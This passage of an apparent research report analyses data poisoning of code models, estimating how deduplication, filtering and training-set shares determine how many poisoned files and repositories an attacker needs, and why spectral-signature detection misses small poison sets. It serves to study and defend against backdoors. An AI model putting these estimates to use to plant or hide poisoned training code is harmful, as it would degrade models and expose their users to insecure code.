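The second and third versions of The Stack, like many other projects, used runs of five tokens and a similarity threshold of 0.7. *Granite Code Models* (2024) describes an exact pass followed by a near-duplicate pass, also with a threshold of 0.7. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) reports that switching from single tokens and a threshold of 0.85 to runs of five tokens and a threshold of 0.7 removed a further 16% to 20% of files in an earlier BigCode dataset.

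Changes in how the dataset was built help explain the drop from 52% to 13% between the last two versions of The Stack, so the drop isn't evidence that GitHub became less repetitive. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that a bug made version 2 discard more files than intended. For version 3, Hugging Face checked the estimated similarity of each proposed pair before accepting it as a match. The crawler also skipped forks with fewer than five stars, which GitHub users give to projects to bookmark them or show they like them.

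Developers can also apply these methods to whole repositories, keeping or removing each one as a unit. Lozhkov and colleagues first dropped repositories whose contents were identical to another's, then compared individual files. Chopra notes that the developers of DeepSeek-Coder deduplicated by repository and those of OpenCoder by file. If a hundred different projects include the same helper file, repository-level deduplication can keep all hundred copies, whereas file-level deduplication would keep one. But file-level deduplication can leave gaps in a project, which matters to developers who train on joined repositories.

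### Copies, near-copies and distinct files

If a developer keeps one file from each cluster of near-duplicates, an attacker gains no more by publishing a thousand copies of a file than by publishing one. Only the number of distinct files left after deduplication matters, and near-deduplication keeps all files that differ enough from one another.

This changes how to read the counts from the code-completion experiments, because the researchers made most of their poisoned files by varying a few originals. The table shows how many would remain if all versions of each original fell into one cluster:

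| Experiment | Poisoned files | Originals | Left if one file per cluster stays | Left if half of each cluster stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghakhani and colleagues | 160 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| CodeBreaker | 160 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Rubel and colleagues, 2% rate | 8,400 | 40 | 40 | 4,200 |

These are lower limits for each rule, since some versions may differ enough to form their own clusters. The published success rates are for the full sets, so we can't tell from them whether ten files would have worked as well as 160. An attacker facing this kind of filter might need 160 substantially different files, which takes more work than making 16 versions of each of ten files.

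The rule for choosing which file to keep also matters. Lozhkov and colleagues preferred files from repositories with more stars and forks, and Hugging Face used stars first and forks second. If a poisoned file is a popular file with a line or two changed, like many of those in Schuster and colleagues' attacks, it will usually share a cluster with the original, and the developer will keep the original and discard the poisoned version. Near-deduplication can thus remove some poison by accident. But stars are weak evidence of trustworthiness, and Wang and colleagues cite research on services that inflate them.

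Tu and colleagues used a gentler rule, keeping about half of each cluster, rounded up. This would leave 50 of 100 near-identical files. It therefore matters in practice whether those 50 influence a model like 50 different files or more like one.

Research on exact repeats gives only a rough answer. Chopra applies a formula from earlier work on repeated training data, in which seeing a file seven times has about the same effect as seeing six new files, and seeing it 26 times has about the same effect as seeing 13. But that formula describes how well a model learns language in general. Chopra also cites two studies on the memorisation of specific texts. In one, memorisation rose faster than in proportion to the number of copies, and in the other it rose only with the logarithm of that number. Chopra makes no claim about how near-copies affect training.

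Near-copies might be more useful than exact copies for a backdoor, because the same trigger appears in slightly different surroundings. Exact repeats can eventually weaken a backdoor, as apparently happened with Wang and colleagues' five poisoned functions.

### Deduplication also removes competing clean code

Tu and colleagues' near-deduplication removed 40% of the files. If an attacker's files all survived such a step, their share of the corpus would rise by two-thirds. This would help an attack that needs a fixed share of the corpus, but not one that needs a fixed number of files.

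For an untriggered bias, the effect of deduplication depends on which clean files it removes. Suppose that 8,000 clean files make the secure choice and 2,000 make the insecure one. Under the counting model described earlier, an attacker needs 6,000 poisoned files to make the two counts equal. Now suppose that 5,000 of the secure files are copies of one popular template and all the other files are distinct. Deduplication leaves about 3,000 secure files and 2,000 insecure ones, so the attacker needs only about 1,000 poisoned files. If the insecure files were the copies instead, perhaps pasted from the same bad tutorial, deduplication would increase the number of poisoned files needed.

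Developers sometimes repeat the smaller dataset instead of shortening the training run. Lozhkov and colleagues trained on their deduplicated data for up to about five passes. A poisoned file that survived deduplication could therefore enter training about five times, along with the clean files around it.

### Training on a project's history

Deduplication is a different problem when developers train on old versions of files as well as current ones, as some now do to teach models how programmers change code. Chopra found that in a random sample of 306 active repositories, all the versions of all the files in a typical repository added up to 19 times the size of the current code. In 25 mature projects, the median was 89 times.

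Exact deduplication removes almost none of this, because each version differs from the last. When Chopra ran BigCode's near-deduplication program on whole histories, what remained was about twice the size of the current code. However, Chopra knows of no published dataset whose developers compare the versions of a file in this way.

One accepted change can therefore enter a history corpus many times. To estimate how often, Chopra traced 2,229 real bug fixes from SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents. The lines of a typical fix were also present in 18 later versions of the files it changed. A poisoned line that a project accepted and never noticed would spread the same way, so one contribution could produce a dozen or more poisoned training documents. They would all be near-copies, whose value is uncertain, as described above.

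Removing the line from the project later would not necessarily remove it from the training data. The program that Chopra tested keeps whichever version comes first in its input, regardless of date. In Chopra's runs, it kept the current version of only 52% of files in the random sample and 40% in the mature projects. For the rest, it kept an older version or a near-copy from elsewhere, which could still contain a line that the maintainers had deleted. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest before deduplication raised the share to 94% with almost no overhead.

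### From training files to repositories

If an attack needs *N* poisoned files in training and a share *s* of the attacker's files gets that far, the attacker has to publish

*N* / *s*

files on average. With *f* files in each repository, this means *N* / (*s* × *f*) repositories. The table uses *s* = 0.2 and *f* = 50 as illustrations. The last two rows apply the same arithmetic to 0.1% of a real corpus, the largest share that Hu and colleagues allow their attacker. They use the 654 million files that Lozhkov and colleagues scanned for malware and the 3.98 billion that Tu and colleagues had left after deduplication.

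| Poisoned files in training | Files to publish | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2 |
| 250 | 1,250 | 25 |
| 2,500 | 12,500 | 250 |
| 654,000 (0.1% of 654 million) | 3.27 million | 65,400 |
| 3.98 million (0.1% of 3.98 billion) | 19.9 million | 398,000 |

One person could publish 25 repositories, but could hardly publish 65,400 without attracting attention. However, nobody has shown that any of the first three counts is enough to plant insecure code in a large code model. The 20 were functions in a fine-tuning set, the 250 were documents that train a model to produce gibberish, and the 2,500 comes from an agent backdoor that almost never worked.

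Fifty files per repository is a reasonable average. Tu and colleagues had about 7.8 billion file records after their first screening, or about 92 per repository. Hugging Face's crawl recorded 43.9 billion files in 224 million repositories, but 28.3 billion of them have no stored content, mostly because they were binary, too large or in no recognised language. The rest average about 70 per repository. Aghakhani and colleagues' smaller Python collection averaged 34.

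The share *s* varies more, and it depends heavily on the programming language. Lozhkov and colleagues list the number of files in 32 popular languages after deduplication and again in the training set for their largest model:

| Language | Files after deduplication | Files in the training set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 56.9 million | 56.2 million | 99% |
| JavaScript | 108.9 million | 66.9 million | 61% |
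| Java | 154.3 million | 62.3 million | 40% |
| HTML | 90.2 million | 5.2 million | 6% |

The developers reduced the amount of Java, JavaScript and HTML so that these languages would not dominate. Nearly every Python file that survived deduplication went into training. These shares leave out earlier losses, such as repositories that the developers never collected or that they excluded because of their licence. Still, for distinct Python files with an acceptable licence, 0.2 may well be too low. Tu and colleagues' pipeline covers 80 language categories, and 51% of its screened file records remained after cleaning and deduplication.

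*N* / *s* is also only an average, and files from the same repository tend to be kept or dropped together. If each repository has a 20% chance of entering the corpus whole and is otherwise left out, an attacker who publishes two repositories of 50 files each will get 20 files through on average, but has a 64% chance of getting none through. With 25 such repositories, the chance of getting at least the expected 250 files through is about 58%.

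### Measurements of what gets through

The best estimate of this share for web text comes from Graf and colleagues, who studied comments on public web pages. They define the chance that a comment reaches the training data as a product of three probabilities:

*P*(included) = *P*(the page accepts comments) × *P*(the text extraction keeps the comment) × *P*(the page passes the filters).

They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. To avoid disturbing real sites, they replaced existing comments in archived pages with their own and ran the results through the tools behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed simple rules about length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the language checks, and 47.1% of those passed a quality classifier, so 5.5% passed all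 three filters. Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives about 0.13%.

At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider this feasible with automated commenting. But most of those attempts would be on pages without a comment section. Once an attacker has posted a comment, its chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so about 6,300 posted comments would be enough on average. This 4% is the figure to compare with *s*, and it is well below 0.2. Web pages are filtered more harshly than code, and a comment's inclusion depends on the quality of a page that the commenter doesn't control.

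This experiment also tested deduplication directly, on a small scale. Adding a filter that removed duplicate documents did not affect how many of the comments survived. This is unsurprising because the filter compared whole pages, and pages with the same comment usually differ in everything else. A code file written entirely by the attacker has no unrelated text to set it apart from its near-copies, so the result is weak evidence about how deduplication would affect them.

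The filters did not single out the planted text either. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, close to the 5.5% for pages with planted ones. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from reproductions of several filtering pipelines, in which poison from published attacks passed about as often as comparable clean text. It also describes a case outside the laboratory involving Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in a maze of meaningless pages. Two Common Crawl archives from 2025 contained 36 pages from one such maze, and one of those pages turned up in FineWeb, a widely used training corpus. That is about 3%, but with a single success the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 15%.

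Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training texts. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but the meaning of about two-thirds of the planted false claims survived. If rewriting affects code similarly, it would probably remove a strange trigger string but might leave an insecure pattern that looks like normal code.

An attacker can sometimes avoid this uncertainty. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten datasets whose publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the images. Some of the domains on these lists had expired, so anyone could buy them and change what later users download. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled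 between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets.

These prices don't carry over to code corpora. The Stack v3 includes the contents of its files, so nobody can change them after publication. Version 2 distributes file identifiers instead. Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, derives each identifier from the file's contents, so a changed file would no longer match. Identifiers like these are essentially the defence that Carlini and colleagues recommend, and six of the ten datasets have adopted it.

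The other attack is more relevant to code. It exploits datasets that copy a site such as Wikipedia at predictable times. An attacker makes an edit just before the copy, and the poisoned text stays in the dataset even if a moderator reverts the edit minutes later. Hugging Face likewise took one snapshot of each repository, so the corpus could contain a bad change that a project reversed soon after the crawler's visit. But an outsider would struggle to predict when a crawler will reach a particular repository among 224 million.

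### Finding a few hundred files among hundreds of millions

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned files it catches. If *M* poisoned files reach a filter with recall *R*, then *M* × (1 − *R*) get past it. Suppose 250 files are enough for the attack. To stop it, the filter has to catch more than 90% of the poisoned files if 2,500 reach it, and more than 99% if 25,000 do.

Even an imperfect filter forces the attacker to create more repositories. With a recall of 90%, the 25 repositories in the earlier illustration become 250, and with 99% they become 2,500. But a filter would need a recall of about 99.96% to make a 250-file attack as laborious as poisoning 0.1% of Lozhkov and colleagues' 654 million files.

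False alarms are the other difficulty. If 250 of 654 million files are poisoned, a filter that wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean files flags about 654,000 of them, or about 2,600 for every poisoned file. No team could review them all by hand. Developers could instead delete every flagged file, since 0.1% of a corpus is a small loss, but this works only if the filter has high recall against an attack its designers have not seen, and if the flagged files are not mostly the scarce, security-related code that a model needs to learn from.

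Existing scans are not designed to find this kind of poisoned file. Lozhkov and colleagues ran an antivirus program, which recognises known malware, over their training data and removed 59,442 files, or 0.009%. A file that merely uses a weak encryption mode is not malware, and thousands of honest programmers have written files like it.

Wang and colleagues tested spectral signatures, a method for finding poisoned samples. It uses a model to turn each training sample into a list of numbers, finds the direction in which these lists vary most, and flags the samples that lie furthest along it. Poisoned samples should stand out as a group because they have something unusual in common. Earlier studies had reported that over 90% of the flagged samples were poisoned when poison made up 1% of the data.

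The method found none of the 8 poisoned functions among 10,000. It also found none of the 20 among 300,000, even with the fixed trigger, which is the easiest to spot. In one respect the test was easier than real use, because the method flags 1.5 times as many samples as there are poisoned ones, and a real developer would not know how many are poisoned.

A short calculation suggests that the method fails because the poisoned samples add too little variance. If a share π of the samples is shifted by a distance *d* in some direction, the shift adds π(1 − π)*d*² to the variance in that direction. Reducing the poison from 1% of the samples to 20 in 300,000 makes this contribution about 150 times smaller. Ordinary differences between functions then determine the direction of greatest variation, and the poisoned samples are no longer at its extreme.

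For the larger dataset, the method flagged only 30 functions, and none of them were among the 20 poisoned ones. We would expect the same from a method with no useful signal, since 30 functions chosen at random would include a poisoned one only about once in 500 tries. Flagging 1% of the dataset might have caught some of the poisoned functions, along with about 3,000 clean ones, but Wang and colleagues report results only for the 30. They also found the method impractically slow at 300,000 samples, a tiny fraction of the number in a pretraining corpus.
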